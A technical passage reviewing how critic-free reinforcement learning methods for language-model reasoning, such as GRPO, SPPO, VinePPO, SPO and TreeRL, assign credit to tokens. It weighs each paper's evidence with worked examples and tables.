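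In a toy test, a small model chose four left or right turns. One path earned 1, all other paths with the same first turn earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. By the end of training, the model never took the best path with GRPO, but took it 75% of the time with λ-GRPO. This isn't really an error in GRPO's credit, because even exact advantages would count against the first turn towards the best path, which has an average reward of −0.75 when the model chooses turns at random. Counting a passage once for each rollout that contains it is also correct, because the average reward depends on how often the policy writes that passage. λ-GRPO gives up some of this accuracy to explore more.

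λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across five mathematics benchmarks. Each configuration had only one training run, the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the margins of error on AIME were around 9 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### When rollouts share no exact text

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* that opposing pushes also cancel approximately in reworded solutions, which still resemble one another. They first recorded every token's probability before and after a single GRPO step. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to the effect of their own weight, which alone would make tokens in correct rollouts more likely and tokens in incorrect rollouts less likely. The proportions that rose and fell were almost the same in correct and incorrect rollouts, and the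 pattern largely disappeared when the update used only correct rollouts.

The reason is that all tokens share the same model weights, so an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in token $j$'s log-probability is approximately $\eta$ times the average of $A_k\,(g_j \cdot g_k)$ over all tokens $k$ in the batch. The inner product $g_j \cdot g_k$ measures how far the gradients of tokens $j$ and $k$ point in the same direction. The term with $k = j$ is the token's own push, and the rest come from other tokens. To find out which of these matter, Cheng and colleagues looked only at the model's last layer. For two occurrences of the same token,

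$$g_j \cdot g_k \approx (h_j \cdot h_k)\,(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k),$$

where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the preceding text and $\pi_j$ is the probability it gave to token $j$. Two occurrences affect each other most when their contexts are similar and the model was unsure of the token both times. If both had a probability of 0.5, the last two factors multiply to 0.25. If both had 0.99, they multiply to 0.0001. Different tokens usually affect each other very little.

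Cheng and colleagues confirmed the pattern experimentally by removing tokens from the update and measuring the effect on a chosen token. When they removed uncertain occurrences of the same token, the chosen token ended up less likely than after the full update in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% when they removed random tokens. But the last-layer approximation is fairly crude, and correctly predicts the direction of a token's change only about 70% of the time.

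An update therefore filters out phrases that are equally common in correct and incorrect rollouts. Suppose a phrase occurs in similar contexts in several of the eight rollouts, so that its gradients are nearly the same. If it appears in one of the two correct rollouts and three of the six incorrect ones, its pushes cancel: 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 0. If it appears in both correct rollouts and three incorrect ones, a net push of +1.73 remains. Cheng and colleagues call this hidden credit assignment. This should work well in Case B, because the model was unsure about the sign and the surrounding algebra is much the same in every rollout.

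The rollouts' gradients seem to overlap as the hypothesis requires. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and measured the effective rank of the gradients in each group, roughly the number of independent directions they span. The effective rank stayed near 2 whether a group had two, four or eight rollouts. If eight gradients of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, GRPO's weights would give an effective rank between 3.5 and 8, depending on how many rollouts were correct. Unequal gradient lengths could explain part of the difference.

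However, comparing rollouts within a single group is very noisy. A useless phrase that has a one-half chance of appearing in each of the eight rollouts gets an average net push of zero, but the standard deviation is 1.41, nearly as large as the +1.73 in the example. The pushes on whatever correct and incorrect rollouts have in common cancel within a group, but chance differences average out only over many groups.

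### Do the surviving pushes reach the right tokens?

Cheng and colleagues took equal numbers of tokens that GRPO had made more likely and tokens it had made less likely. For each token, they sampled 256 continuations from just before it and 256 from just after it. They divided the difference in success rates by $1-q$, where $q$ is the token's probability, to get the token's advantage over the alternatives.

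Tokens that had become more likely were more valuable on average, in both correct and incorrect rollouts. Tokens in correct rollouts tend to be better anyway, so a gap within each kind of rollout suggests that the update distinguishes between tokens that received the same weight. The gap was largest when the comparison covered the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy.

The gap was also small. Cheng and colleagues plot it in thousandths, while the minus sign in Case B raises the chance of success by 0.4. At a success rate of 0.5, the difference for a single token has a standard error of 0.044 even before the division by $1-q$, so the gap appears only in averages over many tokens. Even perfect credit would produce a small average gap, since most tokens barely affect the outcome. The test therefore doesn't show whether GRPO finds the few decisive tokens or slightly favours better tokens everywhere.

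Some gap is also unavoidable if training works at all. To a first approximation, the change in average reward after an update is

$$J(\theta') - J(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\Delta\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Any small update that raises the average reward must tend to increase the probability of tokens with high true advantages. A good critic would produce the same pattern. The measurements support the idea that tokens receive useful credit, but they are weaker evidence that cancellation between similar tokens is the reason.

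Cheng and colleagues found more direct evidence by interfering with cancellation. Performance dropped substantially when they put correct and incorrect rollouts into separate gradient steps. The gap in token value also shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the rewards in a group were the same.

Training software often breaks up groups by accident. In these experiments, each batch had 128 problems with eight rollouts each, and the software split the 1,024 rollouts into four gradient steps according to token count. Rollouts of the same problem could end up in different steps, so their weights no longer added up to zero within each step. The policy also changed between steps, so a later step couldn't exactly cancel an earlier one.

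Cheng and colleagues tried keeping each group together and balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts in each update. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Groups kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 42.3% | 42.4% | 45.0% |

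The largest gain came from the model whose ordinary training run had collapsed, so greater stability may account for much of it. Keeping groups together also restores the exact cancellation on shared prefixes, which happens whether or not the hypothesis is true. Balancing rewards discards some rollouts and changes the mix of problems, which could help for other reasons. These results are a good reason to keep groups together, but they can't show how much of the gain comes from reworded text.

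Cancellation is still the most convincing explanation for why uniform weights are less noisy than they look. It follows from how gradients add up, and the masking experiment confirms its main step. Exact cancellation on shared prefixes is a special case. Cancellation explains how a group of rollouts can remove much of the irrelevant credit, but not how many rollouts it takes to find a decisive token.

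### The value-gradient hypothesis

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) offers a more ambitious explanation. It argues that GRPO doesn't need a critic because information about value is already present in backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards through the network.

Imagine that the state $s_t$ were a list of continuous numbers and that changing it slightly would smoothly change the final reward $R$. Backpropagation would then compute the derivative $\partial R/\partial s_t$, which control theorists call a costate. Averaged over everything that might happen after $s_t$, it equals the gradient of the value:

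$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_t}\,\middle|\,s_t\right] = \frac{\partial V(s_t)}{\partial s_t}$$

Each backward pass would thus give a noisy estimate of how to change the state to make success more likely, without training a separate network to learn the value.

The result requires every step from the model's weights to the reward to be differentiable, the policy to act by adding random noise to a continuous output, and clipping to be inactive. Language models in ordinary GRPO training don't meet the first two conditions, because they choose discrete tokens and a verifier's reward jumps from 0 to 1.

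Asadulaev and colleagues reply that a transformer has a second route for the signal. Through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions, the computation at a later token depends smoothly on internal states at earlier ones. Backpropagation can follow this route even though it can't pass through the choice of a token. They bound the missing part at each step by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}},$$

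where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the missing part is small.

However, the bound is weakest for the decisive tokens, which are the ones the model was unsure about. Near-certain tokens hardly matter. The errors can also build up over a long rollout.

The argument also has a more basic gap. To connect GRPO with the smooth model, the proof multiplies each token's update by that token's own immediate reward. With outcome rewards, that reward is zero for every token except the last, but the real GRPO update has no such factor and weights every token. In GRPO, attention carries back the gradient of the log-probabilities of tokens already written, scaled by one number for the whole rollout. This gradient doesn't contain the derivative of the verifier's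 decision with respect to an earlier step.

Asadulaev and colleagues tested the theory on 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. They computed a score from the strength of the supposed value signal and the room for improvement, then trained each checkpoint with GRPO. The score had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the gain in reward. Combined with the reward before training, it had a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward. So the score may help in choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning.

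However, the task was to copy one of four labels from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the correct label. That made the reward differentiable, as the theory requires. But the model answered with a single token and no chain of thought, so there was no credit to divide between steps, and the experiment can't explain why uniform credit works across thousands of tokens.

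## What whole-rollout comparison loses, and one value per problem

Cancellation within a group removes much of the irrelevant credit, but not all of it. To see what remains, suppose the training program knows a problem's exact success rate, $V(s_1)$, and uses it as the baseline. Every token in a rollout then gets the weight

$$R - V(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t, a_t).$$

The changes in value along a rollout add up to its final reward minus its starting value, so whole-rollout comparison gives each token the sum of all the advantages in the rollout instead of its own advantage.

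In Case B, one in ten of the rollouts that keep the minus sign (+0.4) still end with a wrong answer (−0.9), so every token in them gets −0.5, including the correct sign. One in ten of the rollouts that lose the sign (−0.4) still end with a correct answer (+0.9), so every token in them gets +0.5, including the mistake.

### Good steps penalized and bad steps rewarded

Shan and colleagues illustrate the first error with a rollout whose early steps are right and whose later steps are wrong. Comparing whole rollouts lowers the probability of every step, including the right ones, and they suspect that this limits how far training can improve a model.

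These penalties average out over many rollouts, but the result from a single group can easily be misleading. Suppose eight rollouts share an opening, then four choose a method that works 30% of the time and four choose one that works 10% of the time. If the policy picks either method equally often, the token that selects the better one has a true advantage of +0.1. But late slips spoil most attempts with both methods, so the group pushes that token up only 60% of the time, has no net effect on it 29% of the time, and pushes it down 11% of the time.

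In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, in which mistakes are rewarded. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark mistakes in rollouts that earned a positive weight during the first 50 GRPO updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint, so mistakes were still being rewarded throughout this period.

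In one correct rollout on a triangle problem, a larger model wrote broken formulas, Korean phrases and the stray word "Daisy" before restating the problem and solving it. GRPO gave every token in the rollout a weight of +2.65, as it does for the only correct rollout in a group of eight. The gibberish may have had almost no effect on the outcome, since the model recovered from it. If so, the pushes on those tokens would average close to zero over many rollouts, but a string this rare is unlikely to also appear in a failed rollout of the same group, where it would get an opposing push.

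To measure how much shared credit hurts learning, Lou and colleagues built an artificial task in which every step has its own reward. At each step, a simple policy picks one of 100,000 actions, some of which earn 1 and the rest 0. Giving each step credit for its own reward worked better than giving every step the same credit for the total. The gap grew with longer sequences, rarer good actions and smaller groups, as expected from the sum of advantages. The size of the gap doesn't carry over to language models, because the steps in this task don't affect one another and a verifier that checks only final answers doesn't give a reward for each step.

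The proposed remedy, TACO, reduces the positive weight of tokens that were very unlikely in their context. By default, it counts a token as very unlikely if its probability is below $0.01\,e^{-H_t}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution. The threshold is 1% when one token has all the probability, and 0.1% when ten tokens are equally likely. TACO raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points over GRPO across four models. In a separate test on the smallest model, TACO scored 31.7%, while reducing the weights of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate gave 27.0%.

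The choice of tokens clearly matters, but TACO may not work by correcting credit assignment. It leaves the weights of failed rollouts unchanged, so training now lowers, on average, the probability of a rare token that has no effect on the outcome. Some or all of the gain could come from discouraging rare tokens in general.

### Groups without a signal

If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every weight is zero. For a problem with success rate $p$, the chance of this is

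$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 3% | practically 0 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the share of GRPO rollouts in groups without a signal rose from about 60% to over 80%.

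The main loss is the computation spent generating these rollouts. A better baseline would recover little from them. With a success rate of 0.05 and a perfect baseline, each failure gets a weight of −0.05 and each success +0.95. Failures account for 5% of the average squared weight, so eight failures in a row would barely change the policy.

A group with no reward signal can still affect the model if training includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 MATH problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

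*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints with more all-wrong groups performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't show that the missing signal caused the poor performance, since a weaker model fails every attempt on more problems.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for groups without a signal. DAPO replaces them by sampling again, GRESO uses predictions to skip them, and RL-ZVP gives their tokens weights derived from entropy. Resampling takes many rollouts on hard problems. At a success rate of 0.05, it takes about three groups of eight, or 24 rollouts, to get one group with mixed results. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no problem-selection method can create a gradient on a problem the model never solves.

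### What the extra rollouts buy

A group baseline requires several full rollouts of every problem. Each rollout also trains the policy, but the same budget covers fewer problems. For example, 4,096 rollouts cover 512 problems in groups of eight, or 4,096 problems with one rollout each.

Under RLOO with a group of $G$ rollouts, the variance of a rollout's weight is $G/(G-1)$ times what it would be with a perfect baseline for the problem. It is 14% higher for a group of eight and twice as high for a group of two. So with eight or more rollouts, a better estimate of the problem's success rate can't reduce the noise in individual weights by much.

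Groups also cause delays, because a group isn't complete until its slowest rollout has finished. Xu and Ding simulated agents that use tools over many turns and take very different amounts of time. Collecting 24 rollouts took 486 seconds in groups and 112 seconds without them. Part of this speedup comes from starting 48 independent rollouts and keeping the first 24 to finish. In real training, this selection would favour short attempts and could leave out the long ones needed for hard problems.

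In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Mishra and colleagues argue that larger groups bring diminishing returns for another reason. The effective rank of the gradients stayed near 2 at every group size, so they conclude that extra rollouts refine the same two directions without adding new ones. They attribute the low rank to uniform credit and advantages that sum to zero.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. A group of two can't have a rank above two, so only the larger groups are informative. Advantages that sum to zero don't force the rank down, because multiplying unrelated gradients by such weights leaves them unrelated. The experiment covered one model, one dataset of grade-school problems and a selection of layers, and it included no method with separate weights for each token. Larger groups still learned faster. The low rank may simply reflect how similar attempts at an easy problem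 are.

### SPPO: a value network that reads only the prompt

If the group mainly serves to estimate how hard a problem is, a network could make that estimate from the prompt alone. Wang and colleagues take this approach in SPPO (Sequence-Level PPO). They treat training as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. The prompt is the context, the entire rollout is one action, and the verifier's 0 or 1 is the reward.

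The critic predicts one success probability, $V_\phi(s_1)$, and trains on the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[R\log V_\phi(s_1) + (1-R)\log\left(1-V_\phi(s_1)\right)\right]$$

Like squared error, this loss is smallest when the prediction equals the true success rate, but it punishes confident mistakes much more. Every token in the rollout then gets the same advantage,

$$\hat A = R - V_\phi(s_1),$$

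which goes into PPO's usual clipped objective. The baseline no longer depends on other attempts, so one rollout per problem is enough.

Wang and colleagues trained two reasoning models and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96% | 52.49% |
| PPO | 44.06% | 56.44% |
| RLOO | 46.15% | 57.02% |
| GRPO, eight rollouts per problem | 47.08% | 57.44% |
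| SPPO, critic as large as the policy | 48.06% | 58.11% |
| SPPO, 1.5B critic | – | 58.56% |

SPPO and GRPO appear about equally accurate. For the 7B policy with a critic of equal size, SPPO's entire lead comes from the 2024 AIME, where it scored 50.83% to GRPO's 47.08%, a difference of about one problem out of 30. On the other four benchmarks, SPPO matched GRPO or was slightly behind.

Speed is the more important claim. SPPO reached its best score in about 22 hours, and Wang and colleagues report that it matched GRPO's peak 5.9 times faster. Both methods used 512 problems per step for the 7B policy, so GRPO generated 4,096 rollouts per step and SPPO only 512. The comparison doesn't include GRPO with fewer problems per step, which would also have made updates quicker. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* reports that the number of problems per step and the learning rate can change which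 method for selecting problems looks better, and they could also change how SPPO and GRPO compare.

The small critic reduced memory use by 12.8%, and its 58.56% result suggests that judging a problem's difficulty doesn't require a network as large as the policy. The cross-entropy loss doesn't explain SPPO's success, because an ordinary per-token PPO critic remained as unstable when trained with the same loss.

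### What SPPO gives up

SPPO avoids the temporal credit assignment problem, though Wang and colleagues write that it "effectively solves" it. SPPO's weight is still the sum of all the advantages in the rollout, so it penalizes the correct minus sign in a failed attempt just as GRPO does. Its critic gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so its within-problem AUC is exactly 0.5. SPPO therefore removes the harm that a bad per-token critic can do, along with any benefit from a good one.

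They also describe SPPO's variance as independent of the rollout's length. That is true of the single number $R - V_\phi(s_1)$, but the update multiplies it by the gradients of all the tokens, so a longer rollout still adds more irrelevant gradients.

Because SPPO uses one rollout per problem, it also loses the cancellation that GRPO gets within a group. In Case A, where attempts differ only in a random choice of root, GRPO's pushes on the shared derivation cancel. Under SPPO with a perfect baseline, all 1,000 derivation tokens get +0.5 or −0.5, and this noise averages out only over later attempts or across similar text in other problems. SPPO's results suggest that the extra noise is tolerable, perhaps because the same number of rollouts covers more problems.

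The critic's predictions are also rather rough. On 200 held-out problems, their correlation with the success rates measured from 64 attempts per problem was 0.64. Most problems had success rates near zero or one, but the predictions clustered around 0.6 to 0.7, and they were about 0.5 even for problems that were almost never solved.

Wang and colleagues consider this caution useful because a rare success on a hard problem still gets a strong positive weight. But that weight is only +0.5, and failures on these problems get −0.5, while an accurate baseline would give nearly +1 and nearly 0. The baseline doesn't depend on the tokens, so its errors don't bias the update, but they add noise on problems where a GRPO group would usually have no effect. The average squared weight is $p(1-p) + (V_\phi - p)^2$, which is 0.25 instead of 0 for a problem the model never solves.

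### Estimating the value from past results

A prompt-only value can come from a running record of each problem's results instead of a network trained alongside the policy. Xu and Ding track successes with $\alpha$ and failures with $\beta$, and use $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ as the baseline. After each attempt, they multiply both numbers by a factor $\rho$ and add the new result. The factor is smaller when the policy has changed a lot since the last attempt, so old results fade faster.

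Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 6$, which gives a baseline of 0.25. A correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 before normalization across the batch. With $\rho = 0.875$, the record becomes $\alpha = 2.75$ and $\beta = 5.25$, and the next baseline is 0.34.

The method makes eight initial attempts at each problem, then one rollout each time training returns to it, and it picks problems with intermediate success rates more often. On five mathematics competitions, it averaged 56.0% with a single attempt per problem, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. When the most common of 32 answers was used instead, it scored 63.8%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. *SPO++* (2026) adapts the method to agents whose rollouts finish at different times. It fixes the baseline when a rollout starts and credits the result to the version of the policy that generated the rollout.

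A record of this kind provides no value estimate for a new problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, built a value model that estimates the policy's chance of success from the new prompt and 256 earlier problems with the policy's results on them. A frozen language model turns the prompts into numerical features, and a network pre-trained to make predictions from small tables produces the estimate. When the policy improves, the earlier problems and results given as input change, but the value model's weights stay the same.

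On problems absent from its training, $V_0$ had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.71 for separating those the policy usually solved from those it usually failed. An ordinary value model that kept training alongside the policy had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.56. $V_0$ reached 0.88 to 0.91 on problems that could recur from earlier in training, probably partly because it was familiar with them. $V_0$ estimates value only at the initial state, and the study used it to decide how many rollouts each problem should get and which model should answer a question.

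Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *$V_{0.5}$*, turned it into a training baseline by blending its prediction with the group's average reward. The average gets more weight when it differs from the prediction by more than would be expected by chance. With four or eight rollouts per problem, this method outperformed GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, at the same total number of rollouts per step. The GRPO runs also had a small KL penalty that the others lacked.

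With one or two rollouts, $V_{0.5}$ failed to converge. SPPO's results suggest that using a single rollout doesn't by itself prevent convergence. The blending rule is a likelier cause, because the group average includes the rollout's own reward. In this study, a failure earns −1 and a success +1. If the prediction is 0.8 and the only rollout fails, the result counts as evidence against the prediction, and the rule moves the baseline to −0.44. The failure then gets a weight of −0.56 instead of −1.8, so the rule weakens the update most when the result is most surprising.

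## Branching from partial solutions and pooling similar ones

One value per problem isn't enough to assign credit to a step in the middle of a rollout. That requires estimating how the chance of success changes along the way. Without a value network, the training program can do this in two ways. It can have the policy write new continuations from a partial solution, or it can look up how other rollouts ended after they reached a similar point.

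### Sampling continuations from every step

VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, keeps PPO's clipped update but replaces the critic with Monte Carlo values:

1. The policy writes a rollout, and the training program splits it into reasoning steps.
2. From the start of each step, the policy writes $K$ extra continuations (nine by default), and the verifier scores them.
3. The share of successes is the estimated value $\hat V$ at that point.
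4. Every token in a step gets the same weight, $\hat A = \hat V(\text{end of step}) - \hat V(\text{start of step})$. In the last step, the rollout's actual reward replaces the first term.

The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations, which serve only to estimate values.

The gradient estimate is unbiased for any $K$, even $K = 1$. The continuations from the end of a step come from the current policy, so for any token inside the step, $\hat V(\text{end})$ averages over many rollouts to the value just after that token. The continuations from the start of the step don't depend on the tokens the rollout samples next, so $\hat V(\text{start})$ is a valid baseline and its errors average out. The continuations must be fresh, because if the training rollout's own reward entered $\hat V(\text{start})$, the baseline would depend on the tokens being evaluated.

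### What nine continuations can detect

An estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of 0.17 when the value is 0.5, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24. In Case B, keeping the minus sign raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9. The estimate is less noisy at 0.9, so the standard error of the difference is 0.19, and the shift of 0.4 is about two standard errors.

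That is enough for a useful update. The estimated advantage of the kept sign is positive 96% of the time, zero 3% and negative 1%, whereas under whole-rollout rewards it is negative 10% of the time.

Sampling noise can hide small changes in value. If a step raises the value from 0.50 to 0.55, sampling nine continuations before and nine after the step gives the right sign for the change only about half the time and the wrong sign about a third of the time. Separating the two values by two standard errors would take about 800 continuations from each point.

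With $K = 1$, each estimate is a single success or failure, so a step's weight is −1, 0 or +1. While the outcome is still uncertain, these weights are noisier than those from comparing whole rollouts. At a value of 0.5, the weight has a variance of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the final reward minus a perfect baseline. But once the outcome is settled, all continuations get the same reward and the weight is zero, so the last three steps in the complex-number problem would get no update.

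Most prefixes seem to be settled. VinePPO's estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model had an average error of only 0.03. When the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations is off by 0.14 on average, so an overall error of 0.03 is possible only if most values are close to 0 or 1.

### Gains and costs on short solutions

Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method the same number of training rollouts, 64 per problem, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models and both datasets:

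| Model and dataset | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| 1.1B, MATH | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| 7B, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| 7B, MATH | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

The PPO and VinePPO runs used the same settings, tuned for PPO, and differed only in how they estimated values, so the gain over PPO comes from better value estimates. Accuracy also rose with the number of continuations, $K$. For the smaller model on MATH, it was 19.9% with $K = 1$, 21.2% with $K = 3$ and 23.0% with $K = 9$. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO had higher test accuracy than the other methods, which matters when hard problems with checkable answers are scarce.

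The extra sampling made each training iteration up to five times slower than PPO's for the 1.1B model and up to two times slower for the 7B model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster with the 1.1B model and 1.51 times faster with the 7B model, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer gradient steps, respectively.

These solutions were at most about 1,000 tokens long. A MATH solution has roughly eight steps, and nine continuations from the start of each step produce about 40 times as much text as the rollout itself. This is practical because inference software can generate many continuations in parallel. But if steps stay at 100 tokens, the extra text grows with the square of the rollout's length, so a 23,000-token rollout needs about 24 million extra tokens, or 1,000 times its own length.

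### Cutting where the model was unsure

One way to reduce computation is to split the solution into fewer segments. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ignores line breaks and counts "cutpoints", tokens that the model gave a probability below 0.9. In its SPO-chain method, a new segment begins after every five cutpoints. The idea follows from the $1-q$ limit, since a token with a probability above 0.9 can't change the value by more than 0.1.

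In one example, a woman has 600 pine trees and 24 maples and sells the maples for $300 each. The model wrote 600 × $300 for the maples, and its prediction was uncertain at the digit 6. If it had written a 2 there, the step might have been correct.

SPO-chain reached 56.7% on the grade-school problems with the 1.1B model, compared with VinePPO's 53.4%, and spent less time generating text. Ending a segment after every two cutpoints instead of five was only slightly better, while ending one after every hundred was much worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, SPO-chain matched VinePPO with far fewer segments.

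SPO-chain also changes which tokens receive the credit. A mask restricts the update to the cutpoints, and the confident tokens between them get no weight at all. Guo and colleagues tried the mask on GRPO as well:

| Test accuracy, grade-school problems | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one weight per rollout | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain, one weight per segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

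Weighting each segment separately adds 9.3 percentage points without the mask and 3.1 with it, so the two remedies seem to overlap. The mask needs no extra continuations. It may work by keeping credit away from tokens that couldn't have mattered, and Guo and colleagues suggest that it also reduces overfitting. With the mask, the gradient estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, because a baseline cancels only when the average covers every token the model might have written, and the mask leaves out the likely ones.

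### Trees that reuse their branches

Tree methods train on all the text they generate, whereas VinePPO and SPO-chain discard most of theirs. The policy generates several openings, then several continuations of each, and every path from the prompt to an answer counts as a rollout. The answers at the ends of the paths (the leaves) get rewards of 0 or 1. The value of any earlier point is the average of the values of its branches, calculated backwards from the leaves.

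Guo and colleagues' SPO-tree method builds such trees for long reasoning. The policy writes six segments of 600 tokens, continues each with six more, and writes six endings for each of those, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 rollouts. If every rollout runs to 2,048 tokens, the tree needs about 208,000 tokens, compared with 442,000 for 216 separate rollouts. A segment's weight is its value minus the average value of its siblings, the segments that continue the same prefix.

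*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from complete rollouts instead. The policy writes six, the program picks the two most uncertain tokens in each, and the policy writes two new continuations from each of those places. That makes 6 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 30 rollouts. If the forks fall halfway along on average, the policy generates as much text as it would for 18 full rollouts. In a test on olympiad problems, the trees contained at least one correct answer for 56.9% of the problems and used 22,268 tokens per problem. Sixteen separate rollouts reached 52.4% with 19,858 tokens, and trees with forks at random places reached 54.8% with 24,213 tokens.

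TreeRL weights a segment by adding two differences, the segment's value minus the success rate of the whole tree and the segment's value minus its parent's value. It then divides the sum by the square root of the number of leaves below the segment. To see how the rules differ, suppose a tree has two openings with four endings each, and three of opening A's endings are correct but only one of opening B's. The success rate of the whole tree is 0.5.

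| Segment | Value | Reward minus group average | SPO-tree | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.75 | +0.25 (average of four copies) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Opening B | 0.25 | −0.25 (average of four copies) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Correct ending after A | 1 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Wrong ending after A | 0 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| Correct ending after B | 1 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Wrong ending after B | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

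The openings get the same average credit in all three columns because averaging whole-rollout rewards over shared text already compares success rates. The tree improves the credit given to endings by penalizing failure after a good opening more than failure after a bad one.

### Weak points of the tree estimates

Leaves that share text aren't independent. In SPO-tree, each first segment has 36 leaves. If they were independent, the standard error of the segment's estimated value would be 0.08 when the true value is 0.5. But the leaves branch from only six second segments. If the second segment decides the outcome, the leaves give only six independent results, and the standard error is 0.20.

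TreeRL also includes the original rollout in its value estimates, which can bias them. It forks where its measure of uncertainty is high. It calls this measure entropy, but the formula is $-\log \pi$ of the token actually written, so the forks fall where the model wrote something unlikely. Each fork typically has three leaves below it, the original and two new ones, so a token with a probability of 5% can account for a third of the prefix's estimated value. If unlikely tokens tend to be mistakes, the estimate will be too low. VinePPO avoids this by using only fresh continuations.

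It is also unclear how often each segment should count. In the full policy gradient, an opening counts once for every rollout that contains it. SPO-tree's objective includes each segment once, so a first segment gets the same weight as one of its 36 endings, which is far too little by that standard. TreeRL repeats the opening in every rollout but divides its weight by the square root of the number of rollouts that share it. Dropping this division lowered TreeRL's average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, so the theoretically correct count didn't work best. Hou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on text that appears many times in one update.

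### How much the trees gain

With a 14-billion-parameter model, TreeRL averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for training on 16 separate rollouts per problem with a similar number of generated tokens. For two other models, the gains were 2.1 and 1.3 points. However, TreeRL trained on 30 rollouts per problem. When Hou and colleagues used only 16 from each tree, the average dropped to about 41.3%, slightly below the baseline. The benefit seems to come largely from getting more training rollouts out of the same number of tokens. Sampling was also about twice as slow, because the new branches can't start until the first rollouts have finished.

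SPO-tree's results depend on how much room the model has to answer. Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with limits of 2,048 and then 4,096 tokens, and tested it on 500 MATH problems:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's large lead over GRPO at 2K tokens shrinks to less than a point at 32K. On the 2024 AIME with 32K tokens, both methods scored 33.3%. SPO-tree mostly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but different from solving harder problems. The comparison is also uneven because SPO-tree used the probability mask and GRPO didn't. The mask alone had helped GRPO a great deal on the grade-school problems.

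This tree also assigns credit coarsely over a long solution. Its last segment runs from token 1,200 to the end, so with a limit of 4,096 tokens, up to about 2,900 tokens share one weight. Adding levels would fix that, but each level multiplies the number of branches by six.

### Repairing trees in which every branch fails

A tree whose leaves are all correct or all wrong gives no signal, like a group with equal rewards. In *CATPO*, Singh, Dahiya and Goyal (2026) try to get a signal from the all-wrong trees. They build on TreeRPO, which samples eight continuations at each of three levels and, like SPO-tree, compares siblings.

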